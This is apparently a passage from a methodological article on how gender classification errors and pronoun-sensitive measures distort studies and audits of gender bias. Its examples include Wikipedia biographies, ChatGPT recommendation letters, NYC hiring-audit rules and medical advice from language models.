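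Removing the pronouns first, as Alexander and colleagues did, makes accuracy a better measure of the remaining differences. But accuracy still doesn't separate biased praise from differences in what applicants have done. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the remaining cues "may activate bias in decision-making". Testing that would require evidence about readers, such as how selection committees respond to letters that differ only in those cues.

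### Errors unrelated to the outcome

When a classifier only sorts the texts, the effect of its errors depends on which texts it gets wrong. The simplest case is random error. Suppose the outcome is the share of texts that dwell on family, which is W for texts about women and M for texts about men. Of the texts the classifier labels "female", a share p are really about women. Of those it labels "male", a share q are really about men. If the mislabelled texts are otherwise typical of their true gender, the averages are

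"female" group: p × W + (1 − p) × M

"male" group: q × M + (1 − q) × W

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × (W − M)

If W is 30%, M is 10%, and p and q are both 0.95, the observed gap is 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. If the labels are no better than a coin toss on equal numbers of men and women, p + q is 1 and the observed gap is zero.

Because p and q are precisions, they depend on how common each gender is. Suppose 100 texts are about women and 900 are about men, and the classifier labels 95% of each correctly. It labels 95 texts about women and 45 about men "female", so p is 95/140 = 0.68. With q at 0.99, the observed gap is about two thirds of the true one, even though the classifier is 95% accurate.

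In a simple comparison like the one above, random errors can only hide a real difference, because they shrink the gap. This can stop being true once an analysis includes another variable. Researchers often assume it is always true, but TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan warn against this assumption in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023).

Random labelling errors can lead a researcher to conclude that biographers write differently about women in two jobs when they don't. In a hypothetical sample, 900 of 1,000 nurses and 100 of 1,000 surgeons are women. In both jobs, 30% of the women's biographies and 10% of the men's dwell on family. If a classifier mislabels a random 10% of the women and 10% of the men in each job, it labels 820 nurses "female", of whom 810 are women, and 180 surgeons "female", of whom only 90 are women. The share of biographies that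 dwell on family is then 29.8% for the "female" nurses and 20% for the "female" surgeons.

### Errors related to the outcome

Errors do more damage when they depend on the outcome. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 women's biographies dwell on family, compared with 100 of 1,000 men's. The classifier labels 60 of those 300 women "male" because their biographies often mention their husbands, and gets everyone else right:

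| | Labelled "female" | Labelled "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 940 | 1,060 |
| Biographies that dwell on family | 240 | 160 |
| Share that dwells on family | 25.5% | 15.1% |

The accuracy is 97%, but the gap has fallen from 20 points to about 10. If the same number of errors had fallen on women at random, the formula would give a gap of (1 + 0.943 − 1) × 20 = 18.9 points. The errors shrink the gap so much because each one moves a biography about family from the women's group to the men's. With 125 such errors, both shares would be 20% and the gap would disappear, at an accuracy of almost 94%. With more than 125, a larger share of men's biographies than women's would appear to be about family.

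Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the classifier had mislabelled 60 women whose biographies did not dwell on family, the observed gap would have been 22.5 points.

Women's biographies have features that could cause this kind of error. *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022) notes that many articles about women contain a lot of information about men, such as their husbands' careers. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* found that "her husband" was among the three terms most strongly associated with women born before 1900 in Wikipedia's biography overviews. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) found that women's biographies list a spouse more often than men's. According to *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015), an English article that mentions a divorce is 4.4 times more likely to be about a woman than a man, and the figure was similar in five other languages.

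None of these studies measured labelling errors, and the pronoun-count rule may make far fewer of them than the example assumes. Bamman and Smith found no wrong labels among the 488 Wikipedia biographies that the rule labelled. But most Wikipedia biographies are about men. If 17% of the 488 were about women, as in the WikiBios dataset, the sample included only about 83 women, and finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.6%. At that rate, the example would have 36 errors, and if they were all on women whose biographies dwell on family, the 20-point gap would shrink to about 14 points.

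TeBlunthuis and colleagues show the same problem in real data. They used 448,000 news-site comments that people had labelled for toxicity and for whether the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, matched the human toxicity labels on 92% of the comments, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer disclosed such an identity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but this relationship was not detectable with the human labels.

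In one of their simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome, and the estimated effect had the opposite sign to the true one. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 85% reported scores such as precision or recall, but only 19% stated that the classifier's mistakes could introduce measurement error, and one corrected for those mistakes.

### Pronouns in a sentiment score

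A study with perfect gender labels can still give misleading results if its outcome measure responds to gender words. In *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* (2024), Gin, ten Cate and colleagues analysed 24,187 short records of feedback to 552 medical students. They trained a language model on film reviews to estimate the probability that a text is positive, and planned to compare its scores for women and men.

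Before doing so, they checked how the model responded to pronouns. Its scores were about 5 percentage points lower with feminine pronouns than with masculine ones, and about 10 points lower with neutral ones. Comparing raw scores would therefore have shown more negative feedback for women even if supervisors and students had written about everyone the same way.

The researchers replaced the gendered pronouns with neutral ones in both the film reviews and the feedback, then retrained the model. The retrained model scored feedback about men 1.3 points more positive than feedback about women, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. Adding the original penalty to this difference would have given a gap of about 6 points, most of it due to the model. Neutralising only the women's feedback would have made the problem worse, because the original model scored neutral pronouns lowest.

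The remaining difference is hard to interpret as bias by supervisors. Students wrote 85% of the records, describing feedback they had received. In the supervisors' own records, the gap was 1.4 points with a margin of error of 2.0, so it could be zero. Women and men also received identical average ratings for how much independence they had earned.

### Letters written by ChatGPT

In studies of letters written by ChatGPT, researchers usually don't need to infer anyone's gender because they choose the names or pronouns in the prompt. But some of their outcome measures count gender words. Most of these studies use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary program that is also common in studies of human-written letters.

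Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?* (2024), generated 1,400 letters with GPT-3.5. Most came from six prompts, such as a request to recommend someone for an early career award, used with 100 typically male and 100 typically female names. Letters for female names had more personal pronouns for four of the six prompts and more "social referents" (words for people, such as "friend") for five. They also scored higher for five prompts on "clout", which is meant to reflect status and authority.

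Changing the applicant's gender does not by itself raise the pronoun count, since "he" and "she" each count as one pronoun. A higher count can mean that the model wrote "she" where it would have repeated a man's name, or that it used "I" and "my" more often, neither of which is a judgement of the applicant.

Pronouns also affect LIWC's summary scores. The "analytic" score, which Kaplan and colleagues expected to reflect stereotypes about men's skills, is computed as

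articles + prepositions − pronouns − auxiliary verbs − adverbs − conjunctions − negations

An extra "she" therefore lowers the score. Consistent with this formula, women's letters had more personal pronouns and lower analytic scores for both career-award prompts, but fewer personal pronouns and higher analytic scores for the longer of two prompts about being a good colleague. The differences in pronouns and analytic scores may partly be the same difference counted twice.

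The clout score adds "social words". If these include "he" and "she", using those pronouns more often also raises the score. Kaplan and colleagues interpret the higher clout in women's letters as a possibly paternalistic tone, but more frequent pronouns could explain part of it. Pronouns can't explain every difference. For four prompts, women's letters also had more communal words or more words, such as "helpful", that letter-writing guides advise against. Words about leadership and confidence were less common in women's letters for some prompts and more common for others.

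Mao, Glenn and colleagues tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.0, in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026). They wrote 30 pairs of prompts about applicants to orthopaedic surgery, identical except that one applicant was Hannah ("she") and the other Eric ("he"). They treated LIWC's "Female" and "Male" categories as controls, which is a good way to confirm that the letters used the intended gender without counting it as a finding. But they kept personal pronouns as an outcome:

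| Share of words in the letters | Eric | Hannah | Alex, "he" | Alex, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 9.82% | 10.48% | 9.84% | 9.86% |
| Words for the applicant's gender | 6.03% | 6.35% | 5.51% | 5.92% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.17% | 4.67% | 4.35% | 4.32% |
| Communication words | 0.59% | 0.80% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Prosocial words | 2.83% | 2.81% | 2.79% | 3.27% |

Hannah's letters had significantly more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and communication words. In a letter of about 300 words, the pronoun difference is two words. Roughly half of that difference matches the difference in words for the applicant's gender, so the rest probably comes from pronouns such as "I" and "my".

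When Mao and colleagues repeated the test with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared, but the letters with "she" had more prosocial words, such as "dependable" and "loyal". The researchers suggest that a gendered name and pronoun together give the model a stronger signal than a pronoun alone.

Chance could also explain these results. Each analysis made 30 comparisons at the 5% level, not counting the two controls. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, three or more significant results would occur about 19% of the time. None of the differences would remain significant after a strict correction for 30 tests. The prosocial-word result is more interesting than the pronoun result because it concerns how the model described the applicant, but it needs to be replicated.

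*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) uses the odds ratio to find the nouns and adjectives most typical of each gender in letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model. If "leader" makes up 20 of 1,000 nouns in men's letters and 10 of 1,000 in women's, its odds ratio is (20/980) / (10/990) = 2.02. Pronoun counts don't directly affect these word lists, but gendered nouns such as "daughter" would get extreme ratios for reasons unrelated to praise, so they should be left out or listed separately.

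Wan and colleagues also counted how many sentences were formal, positive or "agentic", portraying someone as assertive and in charge. They report significant gender biases in the letters. A trained model that scores such qualities could respond to the pronoun itself, as the sentiment model for medical students did. Scoring each sentence twice, once with "he" and once with "she", would test this directly.

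These categories therefore need different treatment:

| Outcome | How gender words can affect it |
|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | Counts them directly |
| Analytic score | Subtracts pronouns |
| Social referents and clout | Probably count "he" and "she" |
| Most typical nouns | Can include "daughter" or "wife" |
| Sentiment, formality and agency models | Can respond to pronouns in the sentence |
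| Agentic, communal and prosocial word lists | Little, if the lists contain no gender words |

Social referents made up about 10% of the words in the letters about Eric and Hannah. That is too many to come only from words like "intern" and "ambassador", so the category probably includes other kinds of words too.

Some researchers include gendered nouns on purpose. Rana and colleagues gave words such as "gentleman" and "wife" their own category, so readers can separate differences in these words from differences in words about ability or warmth. They argue that gendered nouns don't show bias by themselves if tone and content are otherwise the same.

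### People whom two labels leave out

The calculations so far assume that every text is about a man or a woman, as does most research. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of which treated gender as binary. Cao and Daumé found a similar share in an earlier sample. They also checked whether 27 papers distinguished gender in language, such as pronouns, from the gender of people, and only 3 did.

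Defenders of binary labels can reply that the labels are accurate enough for comparing averages. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 biographies labelled "female" are about nonbinary people, and that 30% of the other 990 focus on family. The group's average would be 30.7% if all 10 focused on family and 29.7% if none did. Either change is less than one percentage point, which is too small to account for a 20-point gap between the "female" and "male" groups.

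The defence is sound for that purpose, but the same arithmetic prevents the study from showing anything about the 10 people, because biographers could write about them completely differently without visibly changing either average. A study that excludes such people has no findings about them either. Gin and colleagues left three students who were neither male nor female out of their gender comparison because there were too few to support a conclusion. But if every study in a field does this, researchers never learn about such people.

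Adding a third label helps only if the software can use it. Cao and Daumé tested five older systems for linking pronouns to people. These detected at least 95% of uses of "he" and "she" and about 90% of uses of "they", but only about 13% of rarer pronouns such as "ze". Newer language models recognise these pronouns better, but they may still handle the corresponding genders badly. Hafner and colleagues measured how likely 16 models were to use different words to complete phrases such as "The person who has testosterone is". Some models rated nouns for unrelated things as more likely than words such as "nonbinary" and "transgender".

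A study that relies on pronouns can avoid some of these problems by describing its groups accurately. For example, it can call a group "biographies that mostly use 'she'" instead of "biographies of women", which is correct only if the pronouns match each person's gender.

### Checking and correcting the labels

Researchers making claims about women and men can start by checking a random sample of the texts by hand. The sample has to include texts labeled with high confidence, because those labels can be wrong when a woman's biography is mostly about her husband. The checker also needs better evidence of gender than the pronoun count, such as the person's own statement or a careful reading of whom each pronoun refers to.

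Suppose a researcher checks 400 of the 2,000 biographies in the earlier example. On average, the sample would contain:

| Label and topic | Biographies | Checked | Found to be about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Female", family | 240 | 48 | 48 |
| "Female", other | 700 | 140 | 140 |
| "Male", family | 160 | 32 | 12 |
| "Male", other | 900 | 180 | 0 |

Over the whole sample, 3% of the labels are wrong. The breakdown by topic is far more useful, because it shows that 12 of the 32 "male" biographies that dwell on family, or 37.5%, are about women. At that rate, an estimated 60 of all 160 such biographies are about women and 100 are about men. Moving the 60 to the women's group means that 300 of 1,000 women's biographies dwell on family, compared with 100 of 1,000 men's, for a corrected gap of 20 percentage points.

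A correction that ignored the topic would still leave the estimated gap far too small. Overall, 5.7% of the biographies labelled "male" are about women, so under the random-error formula we would divide the observed gap of 10.4 points by 0.943. The result is 11.1 points, barely more than half the true gap.

The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on only 32 checked biographies. If the other labels are all correct, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 16 to 24 points. The 400 hand-checked biographies alone would give an interval of about 13 to 27 points, so the automatic labels still add information. The researcher could narrow the interval by checking the other 128 biographies in the group where the errors occurred.

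Regression methods extend this idea to studies with more variables. TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose maximum likelihood adjustment, which uses the hand-labelled texts to estimate how the classifier's label depends on the true gender, the outcome and any other variables. For a text without a hand label, it weights each possible gender by its probability.

They compared it with three other methods, using 100 to 400 hand-labelled cases in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. When the classifier's errors depended on the outcome, as in the family example, maximum likelihood adjustment and multiple imputation gave estimates close to the true value. Multiple imputation fills in the missing true labels many times at random, according to their estimated probabilities, and combines the results. The other two methods failed. One assumes that errors don't depend on the outcome. The other uses only summary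 error rates, and it also had problems when the errors were random.

Maximum likelihood adjustment requires the researcher to specify what the errors depend on. If the researcher leaves topic out of the model, the adjustment can miss the errors caused by mentions of husbands, just as the simple formula does. Correcting the gender label also doesn't fix a sentiment score that changes with the pronoun, so researchers need to test the outcome measure separately on texts that differ only in their gender words.

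## What it means for bias audits

A bias audit tests whether a system treats or describes people differently by group. Auditors use gender classifiers for three different jobs, and each has its own typical mistake:

| Use of the classifier | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning people to groups | Guessing the gender of applicants who didn't state it | Treating the guesses as recorded gender |
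| Checking anonymisation | Trying to predict gender from redacted applications | Reading a low score as proof that the files are anonymous, or a high one as proof that the hiring model uses gender |
| Counting people in generated text | Labelling the characters in a language model's stories | Treating a count of gendered words as a count of people |

### Applicants whose gender nobody recorded

Audits of hiring software often report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 men and 100 women. If the software selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the software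 in this example just meets the threshold.

Now suppose nobody recorded the applicants' gender and the auditor uses a classifier that labels 190 of the 200 correctly. If the ten errors are all selected women labelled "male", the software appears to select 60 of 110 men and 30 of 90 women, a ratio of 0.61. If they are all rejected women labelled "male", the ratio is 0.98. The classifier is 95% accurate in both cases, but the auditor finds a serious disparity in the first and almost none in the second.

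Such errors are plausible because the hiring software and the classifier can respond to the same words. A classifier might label a woman "male" because her résumé is full of engineering terms, and the software might select her because of those terms. A classifier's near-perfect score on recommendation letters is weak evidence that it will be accurate on résumés, which rarely contain the pronouns that can produce such a score.

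Leaving out everyone of unknown gender doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the 200 applicants had all stated their gender, but another 40 had not, and the software selected 18 of those 40. If the 18 were all men and the other 22 all women, the women's impact ratio would be 0.57. If the 18 were all women and the other 22 all men, women would have the higher selection rate, and the men's ratio would be 0.83. An audit that left out the 40 would publish a ratio of 0.8 in either case.

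This is a practical problem in New York City, where a law requires employers to publish such ratios. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. An earlier study they describe found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. But when Gerchick and colleagues considered what the missing demographic data might contain, they found that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

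### New York City's ban on inferred gender

The law, Local Law 144, applies to software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the software within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In its official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department rules out imputing applicants' demographic information or inferring it with software for these audits.

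The auditor must normally use historical data (data from the tool's real use). If there isn't enough, the auditor can use test data or other employers' historical data. The published summary must give the source of the data and the number of people in an "unknown" category. DCWP has set no standard for test data and no threshold for statistical significance. The auditor can leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so even an employer that records nonbinary applicants may publish no result for them.

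The ban still appears to be in force. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's main page on the law, linked to the same guidance and listed no amendment. Enforcement has been weak but may be getting stricter. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP and to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

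Other rules are less strict or cover different matters. Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* contrasts the city's ban with the rules for the EEO-1, a federal report on the make-up of a company's workforce. Employers completing the EEO-1 can identify an employee's race or ethnicity by observation. The Illinois human rights department drafted detailed rules on how employers must tell applicants about AI, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that the department had postponed them as of June 2026.

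A reasonable argument against the ban is that an audit with many unknowns can hide a disparity that even rough guesses might reveal. But guesses can also create or hide a disparity, as in the example with ten errors, and a reader of the published ratio could not tell. Asking applicants for their gender, with an option not to answer, avoids most of this problem. An employer that can't ask could publish the range of ratios compatible with the unknowns. That range is wide in the example with 40 missing answers, but it accurately reflects what the data show.

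The guidance concerns the audit that the law requires. It doesn't address separate studies by researchers, who often have no gender records to use.

### A hiring audit of real teaching applications

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied the 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district who had submitted both a résumé and video answers to interview questions. Two thirds were women. The researchers gave a language model each applicant's résumé and interview transcript, and asked it to rate the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

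The district had no self-reported gender for these applicants, so someone labelled each one after watching the videos. According to the *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, which accompanies the later published version, a second person labelled 50 of them and agreed on gender 98% of the time. These labels record perceived gender, and under New York's guidance they would probably count as imputed.

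GPT-3.5 gave women the top rating more often than men, although 801 applicants were too few to measure the difference precisely. At lower cutoffs, the rates were nearly equal. A difference in these ratings could mean that the model favours women or that the women were better qualified.

To separate the two explanations, Gaebler and colleagues ran a correspondence experiment, in which otherwise identical applications carry different signs of gender or race:

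1. They removed each applicant's name, titles, third-person pronouns and college, along with mentions of a husband or wife or of being a parent.
2. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four races. Each version had a matching name, title and pronouns, and a college drawn at random from three similar Texas universities.
3. They asked the models to state each invented applicant's gender and race, to check that the signs worked.
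4. They asked the models to rate each version, and compared the averages.

The third step uses the models as gender classifiers, and in most cases their answers matched the intended gender over 90% of the time. The exceptions came mainly from weaker models that refused or gave unusable answers. The researchers only needed to check that a model had registered the cue they planted, so it doesn't matter here whether it inferred the gender or just read "Ms".

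The models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports the same pattern, which the researchers think may come from developers' attempts to correct bias. The differences in average ratings correspond to gaps of a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest gaps at the highest cutoff.

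The published version tests 11 models released by mid-2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In the supplement's observational analysis, almost all the models would potentially fail the four-fifths rule for at least one cutoff or group. Some models generally give higher ratings than others, so the same cutoff can select many applicants with one model and few with another. An audit that reports results for only one cutoff can therefore miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer uses.

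### Predicting gender from redacted applications

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether anonymising the applications would help. They gave GPT-3.5 the redacted versions and found that the impact ratios changed little. They then converted the applications into embeddings and trained a simple classifier to predict gender from them.

In the 2024 results, gender was generally easier to predict from the full applications, but the redacted ones still allowed quite accurate predictions. In the later supplement, redaction made little difference, and the AUC was generally very high for both versions. The later test used a larger embedding model, which may have captured cues that the smaller one missed. How much gender information seems to survive redaction therefore depends partly on the tool an auditor uses to detect it.

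For the same reason, a classifier's failure doesn't prove that a file is anonymous. A better classifier might succeed, as BigBird did on the résumés where a word-frequency model had done worse. An average score can also hide a few people who are easy to identify. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 redacted files still mention a women's college or a men's one, and that the other 950 contain no information about gender. On equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that uses the colleges would be right about all 50 and half of the rest:

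0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%

That accuracy is barely better than guessing, but the redaction has failed completely for 50 people. An auditor should therefore read the files that the classifier labels with the most confidence. A recruiter may also recognise an applicant from a past employer and a project, or find the person online, and a classifier trained only on the files cannot test for either.

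A classifier's success, like a probe's, shows that information about gender is present, but not whether or why the hiring model uses it. Suppose the job is in a nursery, and more women than men in the applicant pool have taught nursery classes. A gender classifier would learn to associate this experience with women. A hiring model that rewards relevant experience would rate the same applicants highly, even if it had no representation of their gender. In the teaching study, the researchers trained the gender predictor separately from the models that rated applicants, so its accuracy doesn't show what those models used.

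The small effect of redaction is also ambiguous. GPT-3.5 might have inferred gender from the remaining text, or the women's and men's applications might have differed in ways that affected the ratings regardless of the applicant's gender. The ratios were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of the names themselves.

Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that deletes names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender before rating anyone. Swapping "Mr" for "Ms" would not change its ratings, so it would pass a name-swap experiment, but it could still penalise experience that is more common among women. To test for this, an auditor could vary the experience, for example by changing "coached softball" to "coached baseball" in otherwise identical applications. If the rating changes for a job that has nothing to do with either sport, the model is using something it shouldn't,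 whether or not it has inferred the applicant's gender.

### Treatment advice after gender markers are removed

*The Medium is the Message*, an MIT study by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), used a model's guesses about gender in another way. The researchers asked four language models whether the patient in each of 208 medical cases should manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a test. They left out conditions that mainly affect one sex. They then edited the messages in nine ways and asked again. Some edits swapped or removed the gender markers, and others added typos, extra white space or more dramatic language.

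Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers measured how often the answers changed when they repeated the original and subtracted that rate. After they removed the gender markers, the advice on managing at home changed 7.4 percentage points more often than it did with repetition alone. Where clinicians' judgements were available, wrong switches to home care rose by 3.3 points. Both figures combine women and men.

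Results split by gender showed that the models gave women worse advice than men on several measures. Across most of the edits, the models were more likely to wrongly tell women that they didn't need to see a clinician. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports about 7% more errors for women, "even when the researchers removed all gender cues". The paper gives that figure for messages with extra white space, which still contained gender markers.

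The paper's main evidence about messages without markers comes from the models' guesses. The researchers removed the markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and compared its advice for patients it guessed were women with its advice for those it guessed were men. They found similar gaps between these inferred groups and argue that audits should examine those gaps.

Inferred groups can be useful for studying how a model treats people it classifies as women. They can't replace recorded gender in a claim about women, because the model may mistake a man for a woman and give him the same poor advice. Differences in advice between inferred groups also don't show that the inferred gender affected the advice. If a model classifies patients with migraine as female more often and patients with chest pain as male more often, the two groups may get different advice because chest pain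 is more urgent. An auditor could check by comparing patients with the same complaint, or by stating a different gender in otherwise identical messages.

In simulated conversations with patients, swapping or removing gender narrowed the accuracy gaps between women and men, but it also lowered overall diagnostic accuracy by more than seven points. The researchers made the edits with a small language model and checked them by hand, but such edits can change more than the intended words.

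*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next study, addresses part of this problem by having ten physicians judge original and edited cases. An edit that changed something medically important should also have changed the physicians' advice, so the researchers separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. On these cases, averaged over edits to gender and tone, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2.

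Changing the tone of a patient's message often hurt the models' performance more than changing the patient's gender. Across all the cases, GPT-4o lost about ten points when the message was made more colourful. The study also found that the models tended to recommend more care than patients needed, whereas the earlier study had stressed wrongly reduced care. These results are good evidence that models respond to irrelevant wording, but they don't establish how much of the harm to women comes from models inferring their gender.

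### Audits that vary the cue and audits that observe

In an experimental audit, researchers choose the gender cues themselves. In the teaching study, they wrote the invented applicants' names and pronouns, so they did not need a classifier to assign the applicants to groups. They did train one on names from voter records, to choose names that strongly signal gender and race. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes another large randomised experiment, by An and colleagues, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. An audit of gender alone would have combined Black men's results with those of other men and could have missed this.

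An observational audit compares outcomes for real people. Unlike an experiment with invented names, it can show how many women an employer's software rejected, but it can't determine by itself why rejection rates differ by gender. It also requires each person's gender, and if nobody recorded it, the auditor may be tempted to use a classifier. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which covers about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, avoids classifier errors by using the gender that candidates declared, but its results apply only to people who chose to declare one.

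New York's law mainly requires observational audits, which compare selection rates between groups. An observational audit and an experiment can produce different results and both be correct. An experiment may find that changing a name has no effect while women's selection rate remains far below men's, because the software relies on experience that fewer women have. The important question is then whether that experience matters for the job, and neither swapping names nor using a gender classifier can settle it.

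### Gendered words in generated text

Some audits examine what a language model writes about people. BOLD, a benchmark that Dhamala and colleagues released in 2021, gives a model the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence, such as one about a profession, and has the model continue it. One of BOLD's measures is the pronoun-count rule with some nouns added. It counts words such as "he", "man" and "boy" against "she", "woman" and "girl" and labels the text by the larger count.

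HELM, a broad set of tests that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds up gendered words over all of a model's answers. It then measures how far the shares are from an equal split. For m masculine and f feminine words, the score is

|m / (m + f) − ½|

A score of 0 means equal numbers of masculine and feminine words, and 0.5 means that only one gender appears. With 80 masculine and 20 feminine words, the score is 0.3.

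Both methods are valid measures of how often a model uses gendered words. They can show that a model usually writes "he" when the prompt leaves gender open. This requires no inference, so the count's simplicity is an advantage, and anyone can check it. The result is misleading, however, when an auditor treats it as a count of people.

Suppose a model writes five stories about women, each with two pronouns, and five about men, each with six. There are 10 feminine words and 30 masculine ones, so the HELM score is 0.25, even though the stories cover women and men equally. Labelling each story first, as BOLD does, would give the correct count of five stories about women and five about men.

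The score also leaves out texts that use neither "he" nor "she". Suppose that, of 100 stories about surgeons, 30 use "he", 10 use "she" and 60 use neither, and that each gendered story has the same number of pronouns. A newer version of the model might use "he" in 12, "she" in 4 and neither in 84. The score is 0.25 both times, although the newer version assigns a gender to far fewer surgeons. An auditor who reports all three counts would show the change.

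Even labelling each text separately can fail when a text mentions several people. "The nurse checked his pulse and brought him some water" has two masculine pronouns, so BOLD's rule would label it male, but the nurse's gender is unstated. HELM measures stereotypes by counting gendered words in texts that mention a given occupation, so the same sentence would add to the association between nurses and men, although the man is the patient.

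An equal split is also only one possible target. In the experiment on descriptions of multiple sclerosis patients, the model made 94% of the patients female, 44 percentage points above an equal split but 18 above the real rate of about 76%. An auditor who wants medically realistic examples should compare the output with the real rate. For stories about surgeons, an auditor might prefer an equal split to the current workforce's gender ratio, but should state that choice.

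More recent studies have moved away from word lists. Gadhia and colleagues' 2026 method uses a second model to identify the main character's gender, so it focuses on one person instead of every pronoun. But a classifier is less transparent than a count and makes its own mistakes, so an auditor should repeat the researchers' check on stories of known gender and include stories with several characters.

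*ProText*, also from 2026, compares each rewritten text with its original. This distinguishes rewrites that add a gender from those that change one, which counting "she" in the rewrites alone would not do.

### What an auditor should report

1. **The source of the gender labels.** The report should state whether they come from people's own answers, records, names, annotators, pronouns or a classifier, and how many people have no label. In an experiment, it should list the cues that the researchers planted and how often the model registered them.
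2. **The baselines.** A classifier's accuracy needs the majority baseline and the score of a pronoun count on the same texts beside it. A count of people in generated text needs the comparison the auditor chose, such as an equal split or real employment figures.
3. **The score without explicit cues.** The report should include the list of removed words, and results for both the original classifier and one retrained on the edited texts. If the classifier will label résumés, the auditor should test it on résumés.
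4. **Errors by group and by outcome.** Separate error rates for women and men are not enough in a hiring audit. The auditor also needs the rates for selected and rejected applicants within each gender, since ten errors among selected women and ten among rejected women had opposite effects on the impact ratio.
5. **The sample size and the uncertainty.** With 100 men and 100 women, selection rates of 50% and 40% give an impact ratio of 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. With ten times as many people, it runs from 0.73 to 0.88. Both intervals include values on either side of the four-fifths threshold, and neither includes the uncertainty from missing or wrong gender labels.
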